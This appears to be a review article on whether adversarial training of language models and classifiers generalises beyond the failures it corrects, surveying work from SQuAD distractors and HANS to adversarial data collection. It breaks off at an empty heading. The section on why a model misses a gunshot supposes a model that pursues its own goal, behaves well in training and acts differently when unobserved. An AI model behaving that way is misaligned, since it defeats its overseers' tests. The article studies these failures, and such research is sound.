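# Concept-level robustness of language models: does adversarial training generalise beyond the failures it has seen?

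## What it means to learn a concept from corrected failures

In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails, pair each one with the correct answer, and train the model on these pairs to make it more reliable. Ordinary training tends to leave rare failures in place because its data contains almost no examples that would correct them. Much of the early work on adversarial training concerned image recognition, but developers now also use it on language models, for instance to stop them from answering harmful requests.

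Concept-level robustness concerns what a model learns from corrected failures. Its designers want it to apply a category, such as "injury" or "harmful request", as they would, including to cases it has never been shown. A model that has seen a hundred of its own failures may have learned the category, or it may have learned only to handle those failures and similar ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, wrote in its 2022 reflections on one of its own projects that if the attacks are too weak to fool a model, the model may learn to resist those attacks without becoming robust.

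### Classifiers and their mistakes

Much of the evidence comes from text classifiers, programs that assign a text to one of a fixed set of categories. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives spam detection and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is favourable) as standard cases. Developers usually build a classifier by supervised learning, in which people label a set of texts by hand and training adjusts the model's parameters to make its outputs match the labels. The classifier is meant to label texts outside that set correctly too. Many classifiers return a probability, and the developers choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes.

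Developers usually fine-tune a model that has already trained on a great deal of text, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier this way to catch every injury in a set of stories. They counted a passage as injurious if it "describes or implies a new physical injury to a human or animal" or the worsening of an existing one.

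Even a category this plain needs detailed rules. According to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a post about the project on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the labellers ended up with eight pages of guidance on edge cases. Harm to vampires, dragons and elves counted as violence, but harm to skeletons, zombies or an AI did not. No one could work out all of these rulings from the word "injury", so a model can know the word's ordinary meaning and still put the boundary in the wrong place.

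A classifier produces a false negative when it misses a true member of the category, such as a stabbing it passes as safe, and a false positive when it flags a harmless case. Lowering the threshold for flagging trades false negatives for false positives, so either rate means little without the other. Accuracy alone can also mislead. If 2 texts in 100 contain an injury, a classifier that passes everything is 98% accurate but misses both injuries.

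### Small edits and unrestricted inputs

An adversarial example is an input found or written to make a model fail. In early work on images, it was usually an ordinary photograph with tiny changes to its pixels, often too small for a person to see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took the success of such changes as a sign that models were "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". The nearest equivalent in text is a misspelling or a synonym. These edits keep the meaning, so the correct answer carries over from the original and nobody has to label the new version.

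Small perturbations also cover very little of what can go wrong. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a defence against small changes to every pixel gives no protection against an attacker who slightly rotates the image. They proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture, provided that a panel of people agreed unanimously that it showed a bird or a bicycle. The model could abstain when unsure, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. People have to judge every unrestricted example because there is no original image whose label can be reused, which makes these examples slow and expensive to collect.

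Unrestricted adversarial examples are the relevant kind for a concept like injury. Ziegler and colleagues let their contractors write whatever story passage they liked. An input can also cause a failure without looking strange. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a language model may refuse an elaborate, machine-optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language.

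Small edits to text can also change the correct label. "The knife missed her hand" and "the knife nicked her hand" differ by one word but belong on opposite sides of the boundary. A model that has learned to ignore small edits in general will misclassify one of them.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\,\Big]$$

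Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct label, drawn from a data source 𝒟. The model's parameters are θ, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The set 𝒮 contains every change δ that the attacker may make.

In the formula, the inner maximisation is the attacker's task. It searches for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that change. Training alternates between the two, so the attacker is always working against the latest version of the model.

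For images, the standard inner search is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random allowed change, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back whenever it leaves the allowed set, and repeats. Words can't be changed in small increments, so researchers working on text use other methods. Some swap words, some ask people to write new passages, and some, including Hu and colleagues, alter the lists of numbers that the model converts words into. When inputs are unrestricted, the expression *x* + δ no longer applies literally, but Ziegler and colleagues' looser description still does. They describe finding inputs on which the model does especially badly and training on them.

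Mądry and colleagues stress that a small inner loss guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds, because the loss is then low for every allowed change. This guarantee applies only to changes within 𝒮, and it assumes that the search found the worst case, since a weak search can produce a low loss even when the model is not robust. They checked this by restarting their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although this could not rule out a much worse point that the method had trouble reaching. When human writers do the search, there is no comparable way to check whether they found the worst case.

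### Robust risk on the training set and beyond it

Write ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) for the result of the inner search, the worst loss that an allowed change to *x* can cause. Hu and colleagues distinguish two averages of this quantity. Written out, they are:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta) \qquad\quad R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

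The empirical robust risk is an average over the *n* training examples. The population robust risk is an average over all inputs that could occur, weighted by their probability under the distribution *q*. Developers care about the population risk, but training can directly lower only the empirical risk.

In image experiments, robustness on training examples can generalise poorly to new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, until it classified the training images correctly even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so the failure to generalise was mainly in its robustness.

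They also proved that some of this gap can come from the amount of data alone. Their simplest case has two classes, each a cloud of points in *d* dimensions. One labelled example can be enough to train a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. But for an attack of fixed size, achieving low robust error requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of *d*, whatever the learning algorithm.

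Longer adversarial training can make a model less robust on images it has not seen. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a CIFAR-10 model through a full training run. Its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Stopping early worked about as well as any remedy they tried. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still treats this overfitting as a known weakness of adversarial training, and finds it more severe when the attacker may make larger changes.

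These experiments are about the mildest possible test of generalisation, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images and the attacker made the same type of change to both. Language adds a problem of coverage. A fixed list of harmful requests omits most of the ways a person might phrase one, and searching around each listed request finds few of the others. Hu and colleagues attribute the past-tense and translation failures to this gap, and their method tries to narrow it by generating many more requests. Nobody can close the gap by listing every possible request. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the number of possible inputs as "beyond hyper-astronomically large", so the failures that developers find will always differ somewhat from the ones they do not foresee.

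A model with low population risk can still be vulnerable to attack. Population risk is an average over ordinary inputs, so failures on a type of input that makes up one in a million of them barely change it, but an attacker can send that type every time.

### Four levels of generalisation

"Does it generalise?" is therefore too coarse a question to put to a corrected model. Four levels, in order of difficulty, make it more exact:

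1. New examples of a trained failure. The model saw some missed knife injuries, and the test uses other knife injuries.
2. A new failure of the same kind. The test uses injuries from guns or clubs, which are also weapons but were absent from the corrections.
3. A new kind of failure. The test uses falls, where there is no weapon and perhaps no attacker.
4. The whole category, including harmless cases just outside it. The model has to catch injuries of every sort and also pass the scene in which a cook slices an onion.

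The closest published precedent for the first three is *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023). It uses test suites with three layers: single test cases, "functionalities" that group cases of one narrow behaviour, and classes that group functionalities. In a sentiment analysis suite, "The movie was not good" is a test case in the functionality "negation of positive statement should be negative", which belongs to the class Negation. Luz de Araujo and Roth train a model on part of a suite, then test it on new cases of a functionality it has seen, a held-out functionality, or a held-out class.

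They warn against relying on the easiest of these scores, because a model can do well on new cases of a familiar functionality by learning which words go with which label in that part of the suite. Gaps in coverage are also a problem. One existing suite checks that a verdict on a film stays the same when "Mary" becomes "Maria", but has no matching check for the names of organisations. A model could learn to handle changes to people's names and still fail badly when an organisation's name changes.

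The levels depend on how the tester groups the failures. A tester who groups injuries by whether a weapon was used will call a gunshot a new failure of the same kind as a stabbing, while one who groups them by the distance between attacker and victim may call it a new kind. Anyone who claims that a model generalises to "unseen" failures therefore needs to say how they grouped the failures.

### An invented example

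The following example and its numbers are made up. A team has an injury classifier that often misses knife injuries. The team collects 100 of the missed scenes, labels each one "injury", and fine-tunes the classifier on them. It then runs four tests of 100 new scenes each. Classifiers A and B are two possible results of this fine-tuning.

| Test set (100 scenes each) | Level | Errors before | Errors, classifier A | Errors, classifier B |
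|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife injuries missed | 1 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Other weapon injuries missed | 2 | 35 | 22 | 6 |
| Falls missed | 3 | 30 | 31 | 9 |
| Harmless kitchen scenes flagged | 4 | 4 | 38 | 5 |

A team that reads only the first row cannot tell which classifier it has, because both look like successes. Pooling the three injury rows does not help much with A. Its false negative rate drops from 35% to about 19%, which looks like broad progress, but A is no better on falls than it was before. A's accuracy over all 400 scenes also rises, from about 73% to 76.5%, but on a recipe site it would block 380 of every 1,000 harmless kitchen scenes, where the old version would block 40.

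A's errors fit a simple rule, that a knife near a person means an injury. All 100 corrections carried the same label and none showed a knife in innocent use, so nothing in them counted against the rule. If fine-tuning had instead made A quicker to flag everything, as a lower threshold does, A should also have caught more falls, but it did not. B comes much closer to the intended boundary, which the team can see only from the lower three rows.

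### Why a model misses a gunshot

Scores show where a model fails but not why. Beth Barnes's short forum post *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* (8 December 2021) begins with four situations in which the method might help, each with a different cause of failure. In the first, the model has learned a poor heuristic from an accident of its training data, such as recognising objects by high-frequency noise in the photographs. In the second, it has an aim of its own and behaves well in training because that serves the aim. In the third, it is generally well-intentioned, but some rare input can trigger bad behaviour. In the fourth, its aims are fine but it lacks competence, as when a driving system fails to recognise an oncoming car.

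These situations call for different adversarial examples. If the model has learned a poor heuristic, any example that separates the heuristic from the intended concept will work, however trivial the failure. A reply to the post describes a classifier trained on dog photographs that all carry the same processing artefact. Adding images of dogs without the artefact shows that the category is "dog" rather than "artefact", which the original photographs leave ambiguous. Barnes argues that when the problem is a rare trigger or incompetence, the search should target the most damaging failures.

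She then considers a model that classifies a scene as free of injury even though someone is shot with a gun, and gives three possible reasons. First, the model may lack a concept of injury that includes bullet wounds, or may not know that being shot at leads to being hit. Second, it may have the concept but assume the designers care only about injuries from swords and knives, because almost all the injuries in training involved those. The third possibility is that the model "understands what you want, but is pursuing some other goal".

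Barnes calls it a capability failure when the model lacks the concept, and an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's aims, when it has a different goal. She is unsure how to classify a model that has the concept but mistakes what the designers want. Her test is whether the problem should shrink or grow as models become more capable. She leans towards shrinking, because a more capable model will be better at guessing what people want and at asking when in doubt. One reader objected that such a model simply has a weak grasp of injury, which would make this a capability failure too. The Astral Codex Ten post is less hopeful. It says ignorance of the world should go away as AI improves, as with a system that avoids murder but does not know that arsenic in food kills people. But it leaves open whether a system that learned not to murder adults, and never extended the rule to children,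 would need a few more examples or millions, or whether no number would be enough.

A tester cannot tell from one missed gunshot why the model missed it. If the model is a general-purpose language model, the tester can ask it in a separate conversation whether the person in the scene was hurt. A correct answer makes it unlikely that the model lacks the concept, but the tester still cannot tell whether it misunderstood the task or had a different goal.

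The remedies differ as well. A model that took "injury" to mean blade wounds needs corrections varied enough to rule that reading out, since more examples of stabbings would only strengthen it. More examples of gunshots may do little for a model that cannot follow the events. The Astral Codex Ten post quotes a scene in which Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the next sentence reports only that the timer ran out. The classifier missed the injury, and a list of weapons would not have helped it. A model with another goal is the hardest case for any test, because if it can recognise when people are checking its behaviour, it can score well at all four levels and still act differently elsewhere.

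## 2017 to 2019: models trained on known failures, tested on variants

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tested this question by training a model on examples it got wrong, then evaluating it on slightly different ones. The strongest model in most of these experiments was the standard version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters. It is tiny beside the models of 2026, so its scores don't show what current models can do, but researchers still use the experimental designs.

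### Distracting sentences

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each correct answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when a model's answer shares only some words with the correct one.

Jia and Liang suspected that models found answers in a paragraph largely by matching words. To test this, they wrote a program to generate sentences that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", took a fake answer from a fixed list, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." After paid workers corrected the grammar, Jia and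 Liang added the sentence to the end of the paragraph.

The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang added a sentence to each passage. In the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. People lost 3.4 points when they saw one such sentence. The models missed a change in meaning, unlike image classifiers, which tend to overreact to meaningless changes.

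Jia and Liang then trained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original data plus a distractor for each training example. Its F1 on paragraphs with distractors was 70.4, against 34.8 for a copy trained on the original data alone. On ordinary paragraphs it did almost as well as the copy (75.1 against 75.8).

Next they moved the distractors to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, so that "Charles Babbage" replaced "Jeff Dean" when a question asked for a person. On these paragraphs the model trained on distractors scored 39.2, only 5 points more than the copy trained without them.

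Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Both habits work on the training examples, but neither depends on whether a sentence answers the question. The change to the distractors was also very mild, because the same program wrote both sets. The altered ones were hardly more than new examples of a trained failure, which is the easiest of the four levels.

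### Inoculation by fine-tuning

By 2019, researchers had built several challenge sets, which are test sets designed to expose a weakness. A low score on one does not show whether a model is incapable of the task or has never seen similar examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out. They took a model trained on an original dataset, fine-tuned it on a small number of challenge examples, and tested it again on the original test set and on challenge examples it had not seen.

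Most of their tests used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their models had trained on MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 such pairs. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| After fine-tuning | What Liu and colleagues infer | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score rises close to the original score, which holds steady | The original data lacked variety | Irrelevant phrases that add word overlap or negation |
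| Neither score changes much | The model has a weakness that exposure does not fix | Spelling errors, very long first sentences |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because of accidental patterns in one of them | Numerical reasoning, Jia and Liang's distractors |

One challenge set adds "and true is true" to the second sentence in each pair, without changing the logical relation between the two sentences. After training on 100 examples, a model called ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores. ESIM and a version of it that could read individual letters both barely improved on spelling errors.

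ESIM also closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples, which seemed too few to teach it arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules classify 82% of the data correctly. The rules give the answer "neither" if "more than" or "less than" appears in the second sentence, "follows" if one of these phrases appears only in the first, and "contradicts" otherwise. None of them involves comparing two numbers. With the distractors, 400 examples closed over 60% of BiDAF's gap but lowered its original score. Liu and colleagues suspected a similar trick there, because the distractor was always the last sentence.

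Even the most favourable outcome is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. The unused challenge examples are built the same way as those used for fine-tuning, so a model can pass by learning to ignore the words "and true is true". Liu and colleagues also warn that we learn little from the method when most of the challenge examples have the same label, because the model can learn to give that label. The 100 knife corrections in the invented example have this flaw.

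### HANS and its withheld subcases

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a shortcut that works well on MultiNLI. A model using it answers that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains every word of the second. McCoy et al. counted 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

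The HANS test set contains 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 30 subcases, and in every pair, all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the subcases. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer, but scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of overlap, when the shortcut was wrong. Guessing would give 50%. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS and did about equally well whether the shortcut was right or wrong, so the shortcut probably did not cause their mistakes.

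McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 subcases to the training data. BERT's score rose to 100% on every type of overlap. A model that ignores word order still scored only 26% on pairs with rearranged words, because it could not distinguish who visited whom.

To see whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, they trained it five more times and left out six different subcases each time. These are some of its scores on subcases it had not trained on:

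| First sentence | Second sentence | Follows? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 100% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | No | 22% | 98% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100% | 0% |
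| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | No | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Yes | 100% | 3% |

The top two rows show real transfer to failures of a related kind. The bottom two rows are subcases that were both held out of the same training run. BERT answered "does not follow" to almost everything in both, so it scored well on the "unless" sentences and badly on the other subcase. A tester who saw only the "unless" sentences would have concluded that BERT understood conditions.

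BERT overcorrected in a similar way on passive sentences. McCoy and colleagues withheld examples in which the second sentence follows from a passive first sentence, but the training data still included many in which it does not. They think BERT may have learned that the second sentence never follows when the first is passive.

On withheld subcases, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% across the 15 where the shortcut fails, but fell from 98% to 73% across the 15 where it works. Across all 30, accuracy rose from about 55% to 64%, a much smaller gain than on the failures alone.

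The fairness of such tests is debatable. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes a 2019 argument by Geiger and colleagues that a test is unfair if the training data cannot support the generalisation it requires, but disputes their definition of fairness. The dispute matters less to developers, because a failure missing from the training data can be just as harmful as one included in it. Between 2020 and 2023, other researchers systematically tested models on whole kinds of failure left out of training.

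McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an outside dataset that uses a different vocabulary and contains comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. Adding the HANS-like examples to training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so sentence length may have been part of what BERT learned.

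Chance may account for some of the scores on individual subcases. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of its final layer. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on examples with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The 100% in the table lies outside this range. Smaller changes on a withheld subcase, each measured in a single run, are less reliable.

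### Which kinds of variety mattered

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, objected that inoculation cannot show whether a model has learned a phenomenon or the quirks of a dataset. They therefore kept the phenomenon fixed and changed one property of the examples at a time. They used a BERT model already trained on MultiNLI.

One phenomenon was the dative alternation, the switch between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". If the allies promise to lend Italy some land, it follows that they promise to lend land to Italy, but not that they promise to lend Italy. At first BERT accepted nearly all of these conclusions, including the contradictory ones. After training on 4,000 examples, it identified about 90% of the contradictions.

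Rozen and colleagues then sorted the sentences by length and grammatical depth. A BERT model trained on simple sentences did well on other simple sentences but worse on complex ones. A model trained on complex sentences did well on both. New verbs made little difference when the sentence structure stayed the same. The training examples therefore needed varied and difficult grammar but not a large vocabulary.

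Numerical reasoning gave almost the opposite result. BERT had to work out, for instance, that a marriage lasting more than 7 years lasted more than 2. After enough training, the complexity of the sentence had little effect on accuracy, but the range of the numbers still had a large effect. When Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. Ordinary inoculation would not have revealed this, because BERT did well when the training and test numbers came from the same wide range.

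They conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers, and suggest that it may mostly have memorised particular pairs. Memorising was possible, since 20 numbers make only 400 ordered pairs. But the narrow training data could also have caused the weakness. After training on 100,000 examples with numbers from 2 to 999, BERT was close to perfect on new sentences, although that range allows almost a million pairs. This suggests that wider training data helped, but not that BERT had learned a rule it could apply to numbers above 999.

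### Surface patterns, uniform examples and small models

A model may fail on variants because it learned a surface pattern, because its training examples were too uniform, or because it was too small to learn anything better. The first two causes often occur together. If every distractor in the training data comes last, a model can handle all of them by ignoring the last sentence.

Larger models made better use of a few counterexamples in their training data, but they still needed those examples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The standard BERT scored 62.5%, a version three times its size scored 71.4%, and the large version of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. When Tu and colleagues removed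 the training pairs that most clearly contradicted the overlap shortcut, most of the models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause such a drop.

Model size made little difference on a harder test, which asks whether two questions with the same words in a different order mean the same thing. All the pre-trained models scored between 36% and 43%, below chance. Training time also complicates comparisons between models. The standard BERT had scored 53.8% on HANS in earlier work, and Tu and colleagues raised its score by almost 9 points by fine-tuning it for longer. In the image experiments, by contrast, longer adversarial training eventually made models less robust on new images.

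Much larger models still had trouble with irrelevant sentences in 2025. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, added irrelevant statements to mathematics problems and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems that needed five steps, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced, fell from 26% with one irrelevant statement to 2% with fifteen. This result is evidence that small model size alone did not cause the 2017 failures. Training on problems with many irrelevant statements improved accuracy, including on problems unlike those in training.

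A model may also have the relevant knowledge without using it. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if BERT already had the grammar HANS requires, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. Otherwise, it would have to learn each construction separately. They added 405 pairs with swapped subjects and objects, about 0.1% of the training data, and averaged the results over 15 runs.

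Accuracy on HANS swaps rose from 19% to 100%. It also rose from 33% to 77% on sentences with relative clauses, such as "the banker who the tourists saw", although the added pairs targeted only swaps. Examples of one construction were therefore enough for some transfer to another, without a larger model. Accuracy on passives rose only from 1% to 29%, and Min and colleagues suspect that BERT had not learned enough about them beforehand. On the other rearranged pairs, where the second sentence does follow from the first, accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. The MultiNLI score did not change, so it did not show this drop.

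For the distractors, the clearest evidence points to uniform training examples. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, repeated Jia and Liang's experiment with a stronger model. They also trained a version on distractors in random positions, with fake answers drawn from the whole training set. Its F1 scores were:

| Distractors in training | Test: at the end | Test: at the start | Test: random position | Test: at the start, new fake answers |
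|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Always at the end, usual fake answers | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| Random position, varied fake answers | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Jia and Liang had changed the distractor's position and the fake answers together, but these scores show the effect of each change. For the version trained on uniform distractors, moving the distractor to the start lowered the score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. Varied training removed almost all of this loss in a model of the same size. Missing word knowledge was a minor factor. When Wang and Bansal also marked synonyms and antonyms for the model, its score with distractors at the end rose by only about 2 points, with or without adversarial training.

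Their four tests still used distractors built by the same basic method, so they do not show whether the model could resist other kinds of distraction. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) found a similar limit in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Training with distracting documents made these models more robust to the same type of noise, but not necessarily to other changes, such as a longer list of documents.

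Training on artificial errors can partly protect a model against natural ones. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on a mixture of artificial spelling errors recovered 20% to 50% of the translation quality lost to natural errors, depending on the language. But a program generates only the kinds of variation its designers thought of. From 2019, researchers increasingly asked people instead to write examples while trying to fool a live model.

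## 2019 to 2021: people write examples that fool a live model

In adversarial data collection, a person writes an example, sees at once how a model answers it, and tries to make the model fail. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied this to natural language inference. A round of their procedure went as follows:

1. The writer reads a short passage and receives a target label. If the label is "definitely correct", the writer has to produce a sentence that follows from the passage.
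2. The writer submits a sentence. The model labels it, and the writer sees how probable the model considers each label.
3. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones.
4. If the model picks a different label, the writer suggests why, and two other people check the example. A third breaks any tie, and examples that still divide them are thrown out.
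5. The writer earns a bonus for each mistake that the checkers confirm.
6. At the end of the round, the researchers train a new model on the collected data, and the writers try to fool that one.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A writer submitted a sentence saying that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect.

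The check in step 4 is essential because a writer can appear to fool the model by submitting an example with the wrong label. In the first round the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of submissions, but the checkers confirmed a mistake on only 18.3%. In the second round they confirmed fewer than half of the apparent mistakes.

Step 6 makes the collection dynamic. In static collection, the writers face the same model throughout.

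### Why it might remove shortcuts

Ordinary data contains few examples where a shortcut fails, as with word overlap in MultiNLI. Writers who are paid each time they fool the model have a reason to look for such examples, and training on them makes the shortcut less useful. Nie and colleagues expected people to keep exploiting a shortcut until training had weakened it. The researchers would not need to know about the shortcut in advance, whereas McCoy and colleagues had to know which shortcuts to test when they designed HANS.

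This argument assumes that the writers produce varied examples, but a writer who finds a trick that works is tempted to repeat it. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to fool a hate speech classifier. Some annotators reused one insulting sentence and changed only the group it named, partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates because a model easily learns to recognise them.

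The argument also depends on mistakes revealing lasting weaknesses. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions that one copy of BERT had answered wrongly, then trained ten more copies on the same data with different random starting points. On average, the new copies answered 19.7% of these questions exactly right, so about a fifth of the mistakes were accidents of one training run. Nie and colleagues reduced this problem in their later rounds by picking a model at random from a set of similar ones for each attempt.

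### Gains on tests from the same kind of collection

Four early studies reported large gains. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers for offensive messages that a BERT classifier would label as safe, and collected 1,000 in each of three rounds. For comparison, they collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a model. Nie and colleagues gathered about 163,000 training pairs over three rounds. Bartolo and colleagues ran three static collections of 10,000 training questions each, in which workers wrote questions about SQuAD's Wikipedia passages to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. Vidgen and colleagues had 20 annotators write about 41,000 entries over four rounds.

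| Study | Adversarial test | Ordinary training data | With adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | New messages from all three rounds (F1) | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Nie and colleagues | New pairs from all three rounds (accuracy) | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Bartolo and colleagues | New questions that fooled RoBERTa (F1) | 22.1 | 41.0 |
| Vidgen and colleagues | New entries from the fourth round (F1) | 60.9 | 76.0 |

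F1 combines the share of true members a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Vidgen and colleagues average the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

The scores in the third column are low partly by design, since the test examples in the first three rows had already fooled a similar model. In every row, the test examples come from the same kind of collection as the adversarial training examples, but about half of the hate speech test entries came from annotators who had written nothing for training. Nie and colleagues' model scored 49.7% on pairs by unseen writers, 4 points below its overall result.

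The retrained models also became harder to fool. In Dinan and colleagues' study, workers could earn up to 5 points at a time for fooling the model, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. The share of entries that fooled the hate speech classifier fell from 54.7% to 27.8% by the third round, then stayed there.

A classifier that resists one kind of attack can still be easy to fool with another. After the third round, Dinan and colleagues let workers write the next line of a conversation, and the average score rose again, to 2.89. When someone in a conversation said they loved to read, one worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count. The classifier was designed to judge single messages, so it was unlikely to catch a reply that is offensive only in context, a weakness the third-round score did not reflect.

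### From one round to the next

Dynamic collection allows a harder test, because a model can take the test from a later round before it trains on any of that round's data. Vidgen and colleagues report these scores:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| + round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
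| + rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| + rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round doubled the score on that round's test but did not improve scores on the tests from rounds 3 and 4. Annotators made up their entries in the first round but based them on real hateful posts in rounds 3 and 4.

The second round helped much more, raising the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by about 14 points before the model had trained on either. In that round, Vidgen and colleagues gave the annotators a list of known weaknesses to try. They also introduced contrast sets, in which an annotator changes an entry just enough to reverse its label, for instance by replacing a minority group with "the local council". Half the entries in rounds 2 to 4 were edits of this kind. The model may have learned more about where hate speech begins and ends, or how these annotators edit sentences.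 Accuracy on a separate suite of functional tests also rose, from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last.

In *Adversarial NLI*, BERT scored 33.4% on the third round after training on the first two, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Training on the third round itself raised this to 46.1%. The writers had tried to fool RoBERTa in that round, so the way Nie and colleagues selected the examples does not fully explain BERT's low score. The third round also added news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages, and this new subject matter may explain part of the gap.

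Dinan and colleagues found some transfer across rounds. A classifier trained on their first adversarial round scored 32.1 on the third round's test, against 12.3 for one trained on the same number of ordinary messages. Each test had only 100 offensive messages, so these scores are rough.

### Ordinary data and harmless cases

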